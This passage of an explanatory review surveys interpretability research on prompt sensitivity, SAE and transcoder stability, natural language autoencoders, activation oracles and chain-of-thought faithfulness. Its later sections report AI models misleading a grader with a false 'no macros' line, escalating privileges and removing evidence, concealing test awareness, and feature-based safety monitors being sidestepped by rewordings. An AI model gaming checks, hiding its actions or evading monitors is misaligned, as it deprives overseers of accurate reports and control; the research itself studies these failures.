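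The headline figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers using the same MMLU questions. On ReClor, a benchmark of logical reading comprehension, the finished predictor scored 0.926 for Qwen3-32B, while the margin alone scored 0.956. The predictor also predicted an average failure rate of 10%, when the actual rate was 2.5%. This test had only 15 failures, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. Some of the MMLU alterations may also change the question. For three of the six kinds of alteration, an AI reviewer rejected every example it saw, but the AUROC was still 0.953 on the versions it accepted.

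Hu and colleagues found stronger evidence by searching for new failures. They had a language model write natural rewordings of 241 fresh MMLU questions. They kept the rewordings with the highest risk scores, generated variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds without looking at Qwen3-32B's answers. Qwen3-32B failed on 20% of the final selection, compared with 2.5% of a group with low risk scores. Across all the rewordings they then checked, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.740 for the margin alone.

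The predictor is more useful for studying failures than for preventing them. It needs the original prompt, its correct answer, and the activations of the reworded prompt up to layer 54. Someone who has all of these can find the failures by running the last ten layers and comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

### Repairing the errors

Growth is a ratio of two distances, so it contains no information about direction. Hu and colleagues split δ, the difference between the activations of the two versions, into a part along its earlier direction and a part at right angles to it:

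δ after layer 54 = (1 + q) × δ after layer 52 + r

Here q is the change along the earlier direction, and r is the change perpendicular to it. If the difference starts with a length of 1, q is 0, and r has a length of 0.75, the new length is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 whichever way r points. But depending on its direction, r could raise or lower the right answer's score.

To test whether the direction of r matters, the researchers took questions with both a failed and a successful rewording and replaced the direction in one with the direction from the other, leaving the lengths unchanged. Giving the failed rewording the successful one's direction corrected 33 of 44 errors (75%). Random directions corrected about 39%, presumably because they also removed the harmful direction. The reverse replacement made 34% of successful rewordings fail, compared with about 1% for random directions. Two rewordings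 with the same displacement and growth can therefore have different results.

Hu and colleagues then tried to repair errors by changing one component, the output of the attention step in layer 54 at the last token. They added the difference between its outputs on the original and reworded prompts. This patch had no clear benefit on average across all rewordings. Many rewordings leave the answer correct, and when one increased the margin, the patch undid the improvement. The researchers therefore restricted the test to failures, settled on a procedure, and ran it on 250 new questions. The patch repaired 13 of 27 errors, while 108 random changes of the same size repaired none.

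Next they rotated the answer options into four orders, so the right answer might be A in one version and C in another. They included only questions that the model answered correctly in every order before any rewording. The experiment produced 37 failures from 32 rewordings. Patching repaired 16 of the 37 failures. Random changes repaired none in 148 attempts, and corrections taken from other questions with the same answer letter repaired 10 in 148.

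Of the 32 rewordings, 28 caused an error in only one order of the options, and none did so in all four. The errors therefore depended on the combination of wording and order rather than on the wording alone. The researchers computed each patch from the original prompt with its options in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show that one fixed correction would work across orders. The attention output seems to carry information about the answer's letter as well as its content. When the researchers inserted the output from the original order into a reordered prompt, the model chose the old letter in 25% of cases, compared with 0.5% without the change. However, that replacement was typically about five times as large as the ordinary patch, so the two results are not directly comparable.

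Patching a single activation also doesn't reproduce the full effect of a rewording. Across 601 rewordings of ReClor questions, the margin changed by an average of 1.15, ignoring the sign. Inserting only the last token's layer 54 activation from the reworded run into the original run changed it by an average of 0.90. The two effects differed by an average of 0.39, about a third of the full effect. As in Liu and Chu's patching test, most of this gap presumably comes from the other token positions. A gradient estimated the patch's effect with an average error of 0.18, and averaging gradients along the path between the two activations reduced the error to 0.13. Better estimates of the patch's effect can't close the 0.39 gap, because patching one activation is a different intervention from changing the prompt.

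### Adding one word to a question

Attribution graphs might show which features a rewording adds to a model's computation. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) combined such graphs with a test of seven models on 900 questions, split equally between MMLU, ARC-Easy (elementary science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They added a single word to the end of each question, such as "kindly", "banana" or an insult, and required the model to answer with one token. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the models could answer freely.

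| Model | No added word | Polite word | Random word | Strong profanity | Free answer, no added word | Free answer, random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 38.2 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 | 39.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 30.8 | 30.4 |
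| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 |

Random words lowered accuracy more than strong profanity did in six of the seven models, so hostility can't be the main cause of the losses. Shimgekar and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the effect of toxicity, and accuracy did fall as the insults got stronger in four of the models. Most of Gemini's loss came from mathematics, where a random word lowered its accuracy from 82% to 53%.

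The effects were much weaker when the models could write a full answer. Only 4 of the 35 comparisons between a type of added word and no added word were statistically significant, all for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen2.5-7B. One likely reason is that a model limited to one token has to answer immediately after reading "banana". Some of the results for other positions fit this explanation. Profanity lowered Gemini's accuracy by 21% relative to its starting level when it came at the end of the question, but by only 2% when it came in the middle. However, several of the smaller models did worse with the word in the middle, so position can't explain all the results.

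Shimgekar and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B. For each question, they measured how much each feature's activation varied depending on which words were added. They called the most stable quarter of the features "core" and the most variable quarter "variant". On ARC-Easy, adding a random word raised the activation of variant features by 155% on average and their influence on the answer by 55%. The activation of core features fell by 32% and their influence by 26%, but neither fall was statistically significant. With strong profanity, the activation of variant features rose by 163% and their influence by 70%, and the falls in core features were statistically significant. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words may redirect computation away from stable reasoning.

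This interpretation goes well beyond the evidence. A feature for "banana" is inactive on the original question and active once the word is added, so it counts as a variant feature by definition. The study's examples suggest that many variant features are of this kind. The most active feature for an added word usually represented that word or something similar, such as "please" or a swear word. The graphs therefore show that the models represented the added word, but not that its features displaced the reasoning. Interference from those features could be part of the cause, but the study didn't test this.

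On MMLU, adding random words lowered the accuracy of all seven models. The proposed explanation requires the average influence of variant features to rise, but it fell by 19%, a change that was not statistically significant. Shimgekar and colleagues did not test causation by suppressing the features for the added words and checking whether the right answer returned. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of experiment with planned rhymes.

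The replacement model used to draw the graphs may also be sensitive to changes that don't affect the original model. In a version of Qwen3-1.7B with parts replaced by transcoders, random words lowered accuracy from 29.3% to 23.7%, while the original model's accuracy barely changed, going from 28.0% to 28.3%. Chance may account for some of this small difference.

### Unstable interactions behind a stable answer

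A model may also give the same answer to two prompts for different reasons. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for this in 50 open models by measuring how words in a question act together. Their example is the phrase "green hand", which can mean a beginner. Let v be the log odds that the model gives the right answer, measured with some of the words masked. The interaction between the two words is

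I(green, hand) = v(both visible) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

If these values are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the interaction is 1.6, the part of the effect that neither word produces on its own. For larger groups, the formula adds and subtracts the scores for every subset of the words. The interactions add up exactly to the model's score on every masked version of the question. A question and options with 13 words have 8,192 masked versions, so the full calculation takes a lot of computation.

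Qin and colleagues then made small changes to the prompt's layout, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In one example, the question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

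They counted an interaction as stable if it kept its sign and changed by less than a factor of two. When the model's answer changed, about half of the important interactions reversed their sign, and only 3–7% were stable. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The researchers also calculated each model's average relative change, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2. The scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An interaction scores 1.27 if it is about four and a half times as large under one layout as under the other.

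Larger models had more stable interactions than smaller ones in the same series, and models fine-tuned to follow instructions nearly always had more stable interactions than their base models. Including even one worked example in the prompt also made interactions more stable. Mixture-of-experts models were less stable than ordinary ones, possibly because a change of layout can send the same words to different experts. All four differences were greatest for interactions among few words, and interactions among many words remained very unstable.

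The method behind these results uses only a model's output scores on masked questions, so the results are not direct evidence that models reason differently about prompts that differ only in layout. Masking leaves text unlike anything people write, and the model's scores for it may be erratic. The arithmetic can also magnify small changes. An interaction among k words combines 2ᵏ scores. If a new layout shifted each score independently by about 0.1, a two-word interaction would typically shift by 0.2 and an eight-word interaction by 1.6. Interactions among many words could therefore be the least stable even if the model handled complex patterns as reliably as simple ones.

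An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that nothing important happened, because when a model scores its top answer far above the others, the scores can change a lot without changing the answer. Models with less stable interactions tended to give less consistent answers across layouts, which suggests that the stability measure captures something real. But anyone who only wants to know how consistent a model is can ask it the same questions in several layouts, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

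### Do explanations survive rewording?

Explanations can themselves be sensitive to small changes in the input. In 2017, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made small changes to photographs that left an image classifier's label the same but made its saliency map highlight different parts of the picture. For language models, Ladner and Althoff examined the 20 most active SAE and transcoder features for one word in each of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. They then reworded the text before that word, either by replacing one word with a synonym or by having a language model paraphrase all of it.

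They measured the agreement between two lists of features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If two lists of 20 share 15 features, they contain 25 different features in total, and the index is 15/25 = 0.6. The table shows averages across layers, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets:

| Model | Tool | One synonym | Full paraphrase |
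|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 (11 of 20) | 0.13 (5 of 20) |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 (18) | 0.54 (14) |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 (18) | 0.54 (14) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 (15) | 0.31 (9) |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 (16) | 0.44 (12) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 (16) | 0.38 (11) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 (16) | 0.42 (12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 (16) | 0.35 (10) |
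| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 (13) | 0.20 (7) |

For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations of all its rewordings and drew the smallest box that contained them, with one range for each entry of the activation. They then searched the box for the point where the list of features changed most, so the reported numbers describe that point rather than the rewordings themselves. Most points in such a box probably correspond to no sentence. For example, an activation in GPT-2 has 768 entries. If two sentences differ in every entry, their box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and the sentences occupy only two of them. The overlap for real rewordings could therefore be much higher than reported.

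The same caution applies to the most alarming example, a request to "culture a sample using laboratory equipment". The SAE's eight most active features at "culture" included four related to biology, so a safety monitor that checked such features might block the request. Rewordings such as replacing "someone" with "somebody" earlier in the sentence defined the box, and a targeted search inside it found a point where all four biology features had dropped out of the top eight. A feature-based monitor therefore isn't guaranteed to detect such a request, though this doesn't show that writing "somebody" would evade it.

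A search can miss even worse points, so Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification to calculate guarantees. For every feature, they computed the lowest and highest activation possible in the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. They applied this to an SAE for the sixth layer of GPT-2 and tried to improve the result by retraining the SAE. One training method, which penalised the size of the set of errors the SAE could make within the box, reduced the guaranteed limit on reconstruction error by about 90%.

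However, the features hardly became more stable. Even after retraining, the proof could guarantee only that two or three of the original top 20 would remain. The retrained SAE also had only about 14 active features on an average input, down from 74, so a list of 20 would usually include some inactive features, which makes its stability harder to interpret.

Ladner and Althoff think much of the remaining instability comes from the model. When one word was replaced with a synonym, GPT-2's most probable next token changed in 21% of cases. A faithful explanation should change when the model's computation changes, so low overlap doesn't by itself show that an SAE has failed. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping the classifier's label fixed.

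But the 21% can't explain all of the instability. The model's top choices for the next word of a Wikipedia sentence often have similar scores, so many of these changes may reflect tiny shifts in those scores. Stability also differs between tools applied to the same model. In the worst case found with one synonym replaced, the GPT-2 SAE kept about 11 of its top 20 features, while the transcoders kept about 18. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE was more stable. SAEs and transcoders describe different things, so some difference is reasonable, but one this large suggests that the choice of tool contributes to the instability.

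Testing real rewordings that barely change the model's output probabilities would help separate the two causes. Researchers could compare the overlap for these sentences with the overlap for unrelated ones as a baseline, much as other tests use random networks. They could then check individual cases by intervening on the model. For example, if a biology feature disappears from the explanation of a reworded request, they can remove that feature's direction from the model's activation. If this changes the answer in the same way as it did for the original request, the model was probably still using the information even though it was missing from the new explanation.

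## Can a model's internal states be reliably put into words?

A list of active features still needs someone to label the features and work out what they mean together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method Anthropic published in May 2026, skips this step by having a language model describe an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study:

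1. The first copy, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The researchers replace the embedding of one placeholder token in this prompt with the activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, gets only those passages. It has the original model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final linear step that outputs a guess at the activation.
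3. Training compares the guess ĥ with the original activation h. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared distance |h − ĥ|². The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes the descriptions that led to better guesses more likely.

An ordinary copy of the model writes nonsense when it is given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both copies on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. Later, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of these examples.

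The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the mean-centered version of the reconstruction error used for transcoders. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. Scores are about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, and for three Claude models they reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

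### Rebuilding an activation without describing it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related to what the activation represents. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but a text can do that without being true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "about Portugal" whenever a text is about Peru, and "about Japan" whenever it is about Kenya. The reconstructor can learn this code because the two are trained together, and the reward will be as high as for true descriptions.

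*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's normal guesses and the other from guesses it had deliberately made false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in their descriptions fitted the text.

| Starting examples | Variance explained before reinforcement learning | Variance explained at the end | Claims that fit the text before | Claims that fit the text at the end |
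|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were wrong. This is probably partly because the last passage of each description usually quotes the final word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on that passage alone reached 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn, as in the Portugal example.

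Training does remove some falsehoods. In another version, Claude ended every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and training removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that is always the same takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information. The reward therefore discourages useless statements, whether they are true or false.

### What the tests found

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate than these small ones. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Its errors tend to be close to the truth. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle the passage never mentioned.

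Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim is more likely to be true. True claims recur more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second sign is too noisy to judge individual claims. Both results come from claims about the text, which a reader can check. Nobody knows whether they also hold for claims about what the model believes or plans.

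The researchers also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information doesn't seem to depend on odd wording. But this test would not catch the Portugal code, because a French translation would still name Portugal.

On five tasks where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small (from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Opus 4.6), and a model that only read the prompt would probably do well on all five. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Qwen3-8B had to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost all of 32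 phrasings of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had but could not report when asked.

A second test examined whether NLA descriptions could show why the model had made a mistake. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it chose the wrong option, the researchers removed the mark and asked again, to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from an NLA description which errors the mark had caused. Neither a better NLA design nor training the NLA beyond the first 100 steps improved the judge's performance. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different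 prompt.

Their results also show that the descriptions, after early gains, became less informative about a book's period and how the model solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction, which was being rewarded, kept improving. They tried adding a reward for accurate claims, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8. When they used it throughout training, the NLA avoided errors by becoming vague, with phrases like "likely university setting". Using it only for the last 50 steps made claims more accurate with little extra vagueness. But the judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations. It ignored claims about the model's inner state, which matter most, so this training doesn't directly correct them.

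### Checking descriptions by other means

Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis and look for separate evidence. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Its NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, and suggested that the model was representing the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English, with the answers left in the original language.

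In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran.

They could also test a description by editing it. Returning to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, they took the NLA's description at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

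steering direction = R(edited text) − R(original text)

where R stands for the reconstructor. Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and the steering succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. This shows that the description has some connection to the plan, but an edit that contains the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

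Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with the resulting difference. This made odd answers much more common than steering with a random direction did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

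The same dispute affects the best-known use of NLAs, detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing of the kind. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

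Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe the model's true belief, so they changed things that ought to affect it. The model's measured awareness of being tested rose when they steered it towards a direction representing that awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way.

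The percentages also depend on an arbitrary rule. A transcript counts as showing awareness if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens mentions a test. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning one by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be counted wrongly. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than the model expressed in its writing, and descriptions of even the tokens next to those remarks didn't mention a test.

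### A control for the specific claim

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a standard of evidence for disputes of this kind. Since neither decoding a piece of information nor editing the place where it seems to be proves that the model uses it, researchers should repeat the experiment with a control that matches the original as closely as possible but has lost the identity of the information in question:

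specificity = effect of the tested intervention − effect of the matched control

The experiments behind the proposal used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three small open models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested for this gave the expert's opinion as the reason in at most 1.8% of explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The explanations could still have depended on the expert's opinion without mentioning it.

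In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found directions that predicted which option the expert had named with an R² of 0.95. Editing activations along these directions changed the explanation more than editing along a random direction of similar geometry. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the effect, so most of it was unrelated to which option the expert had named. The random control alone would not have revealed this. A fourth model passed one version of the test, but the edits in the two conditions were of unequal size. Under the standard, a claim that fails the test is only "not established", because the model may use the information in some other way.

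By this standard, the random direction in the odd-number experiment is a weak control. A better control would change a detail of the same description that is unrelated to the reward, pass the edited description through the same reconstructor, and scale the resulting edit to the same size. For test awareness, a suitable control would be prompts that look as artificial as a benchmark but come from real users, such as exam questions that students paste in. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real messages flagged as harmful, which are a harder comparison than ordinary messages but don't necessarily look artificial.

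### Activation oracles

An NLA decides for itself what to mention. An activation oracle answers a question that the researcher chooses. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the target model to take activations as part of its prompt. At each placeholder token, they add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h after its second layer, scaled to the same length:

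new activation = h + |h| × v/|v|

The oracle receives an activation followed by a question in ordinary words, such as whether the text is positive. It trains on about a million examples with known answers, including yes-or-no questions about texts, questions about system prompts, and predicting the words just before or after the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could find information that was not in the text. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva". When asked about facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles had never seen these facts, so they must have got some of them from the activations.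 However, most of their answers were wrong, and they are not trained to express uncertainty.

The oracle can give a false answer because it is a capable language model and may guess from the question. It may also reconstruct the words near the activation and answer from those, which researchers call text inversion. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested for this by giving Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or lacked a vital fact. They took activations from the same neutral phrases in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of 54 comparisons and never identified the missing fact. In a separate test, almost half of its answers were too vague to be clearly right or wrong.

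Eftekharizadeh's standard calls for this kind of control, though it may underestimate what the oracle can detect. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles often answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for flattery, an oracle's answers were no better than chance, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues also found that when they steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before any change was visible in the text.

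Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on better questions and on activations from several layers, which made invented details less common, though still frequent. They also recommend asking the same question several times. On a task of finding a secret word, 46.6% of single answers were right. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that standard. Checking for agreement doesn't help when an oracle repeats the same error every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the results of arithmetic problems, it kept answering 10 or 12, even when the result was −8,369.

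### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words without using a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents it as an improvement on the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. The new method first estimates how a small change at layer ℓ usually affects the final layer:

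J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), rescaling it and applying the unembedding matrix gives a score for each token. High-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. If J(ℓ) left every vector unchanged, this would be the ordinary logit lens.

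When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and others on the work. In one of them, Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model.

The lens can't produce a made-up explanation, but a reader can misinterpret the words it shows. If "fake" and "fictional" appear during a safety test, the model may be representing the test as fake, or it may be representing a forged document in the story. The lens also relies on an activation's average effect, which may differ from its effect on the current prompt. The basic lens is limited to single tokens, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

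Researchers can test an interpretation of a model's internal states by changing those states. Removing the directions for words like "fake" sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before, so these representations can affect what it does. To show that the behaviour changed because the model was less suspicious of being tested, researchers would need to compare this result with the effect of removing equally strong directions for unrelated words.

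Two refinements are meant to reduce noise. The R-lens changes how the calculation passes gradients back through the layers. The J++ lens makes the same change, sorts activations into clusters and computes a separate matrix for each. It then combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor results. It also filters out meaningless words. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Tests where the intermediate steps are known are important because discarding unreadable results would make any lens look better.

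### Does written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues, among others, tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. They put a hint in the prompt, such as a user's opinion or a mark beside one option, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They counted the reasoning as unfaithful if it didn't mention the hint.

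*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated this test on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The three kinds of hint were a Stanford professor's opinion, hidden metadata and black squares. For every model, dataset and kind of hint, the test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful, and for metadata and squares it classed nearly all of it that way.

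They argue that an account that leaves out a cause is incomplete, but not necessarily false. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of the cases that had failed the hint test, so the model had been using what it wrote. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the hint's effect passes through the written text, also found that the reasoning could carry some of that effect without mentioning the hint.

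Neither result shows that the stated reasons are the real ones. A model might adopt the professor's answer, invent an argument for it and then rely on that argument. Replacing the argument with dots could then change the answer, but a reader who thought the answer originally came from the argument would still be wrong.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and squares hints, it barely rose. They interpret the increase as a sign of incompleteness, but the chance can be high even when few responses mention the hint. If each response had a 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time.

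In introspection tests, researchers ask a model about its internal state. In 2025, Lindsey added a direction for a chosen concept to a model's activations and found that models could sometimes detect a change and name the concept. The researcher knows the right answer in such a test, which is a great advantage over asking a model why it did something. But the added direction could also make the model more likely to name the concept without detecting a change, so the test needs controls. Karvonen and colleagues cite related work in which models trained to explain their own computations did so better than a different model could. Neither finding shows that a model can report the causes of an ordinary answer, and the explanations in Eftekharizadeh's experiments almost never reported those causes.

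### Reasoning that models do not write down

Several findings from 2026 suggest that recent models process information that never appears in their writing. The odd-number experiment is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on an NLA. Changing the reward changed Opus 4.6's answers, and its output never mentioned the reward. But the effect is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

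Other cases depend more on NLA descriptions. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output did not mention. Bazzani and Mossing cite another case, in which an early version of the same model found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence, which the descriptions presented as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

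In the macro case, anyone can see the false line in the code, and only the motive comes from the NLA. In the Opus 4.8 cases, the NLA's description is the main evidence that the model was thinking about a grader, so interpretations of those cases need more support from other methods. For Opus 4.6, measured test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never expressed suspicion in writing. These results show that the absence of written suspicion is weak evidence that a model has no suspicions. They don't show how quickly unwritten reasoning is increasing, which would require applying the same measure to successive models.

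## Do interpretability tools beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

When a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks it into features, researchers have no correct answer to check the result against, so a plausible explanation may still be wrong. They can instead test the tool on a task with known answers, such as picking out the harmful requests in a labelled set, so that its score doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds.

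The score also has to be compared with that of a simpler method. An accuracy of 90% is unimpressive if counting words gives 91%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a 2025 post by researchers who had hoped SAEs would outperform simpler methods, describes how promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare against.

### Detecting harmful requests

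In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had about 4,000 prompts, some with added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. It also had harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. To test on unfamiliar data, they used other collections of prompts, new jailbreaks and new types of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

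The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every direction in the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training set. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features should pick up fewer of them.

The linear probe instead generalized better than the SAE probes, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training prompts. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

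Part of the problem was information missing from the SAE's reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, up from less than 0.1% with the original activations.

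The SAEs also helped reveal flaws in the training data. A feature that detected question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless training prompts included questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's success. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in other datasets without an SAE by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

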